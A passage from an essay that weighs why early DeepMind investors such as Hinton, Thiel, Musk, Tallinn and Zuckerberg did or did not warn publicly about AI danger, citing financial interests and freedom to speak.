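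Hinton's case shows how hard it is to infer an investor's views from the lack of a public warning. He was probably the shareholder best able to judge DeepMind's research, and Volodymyr Mnih, the first author of the Atari paper, had been his doctoral student. In an exchange that *Book review* quotes from Mallaby, Hinton told Bostrom he thought political systems would use AI "to terrorize people". When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research anyway, Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

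Hinton expected serious harm from governments rather than from an out-of-control machine, but he continued his work. He began warning about human extinction only in 2023, when he left Google, and said then that he had until recently thought machines capable of causing it were decades away. In 2014, his estimate of when they would arrive seems to have been closer to Thiel's than to Musk's.

Money is another reason to keep quiet. Before the sale, a public statement that DeepMind might help destroy humanity could have put off buyers, and Founders Fund would have had to answer to its own investors for a lower price. This could explain why Nosek and Swanson gave no public warning while they were directors.

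Financial interest is a weaker explanation for Thiel's remarks in December 2014. Google had owned DeepMind for almost a year by then, so he had no shares in it to protect. He still had an interest in Vicarious, but telling an audience that nobody had a clue how to make AI friendly hardly protected it. Thiel denied only that the danger was close, while an investor who wanted to reassure people would have denied the danger itself. Tallinn's financial interest didn't stop him from warning about AI throughout his two years as a director.

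Musk and Tallinn were unusually free to speak. They had invested their own money, so no outside investors could complain, and neither depended on AI for a living. By contrast, Zuckerberg ran a public company that was hiring AI researchers, and Swanson was advising someone else's firm. Musk was also so famous that reporters asked him about almost anything, and he gave his first serious warning in answer to a question about his investments. If a reporter had asked Chau the same question on live television, she might have given a warning too.

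Differences in how free investors were to speak can therefore explain much of the silence, so the investors who said nothing are weak evidence either way. But Thiel was rich, outspoken and used to holding unpopular opinions, and he did answer the question, as did Zuckerberg. They are the only two investors whose views we know, apart from Musk and Tallinn. Both had good sources of information about AI research, and neither thought the danger was near.
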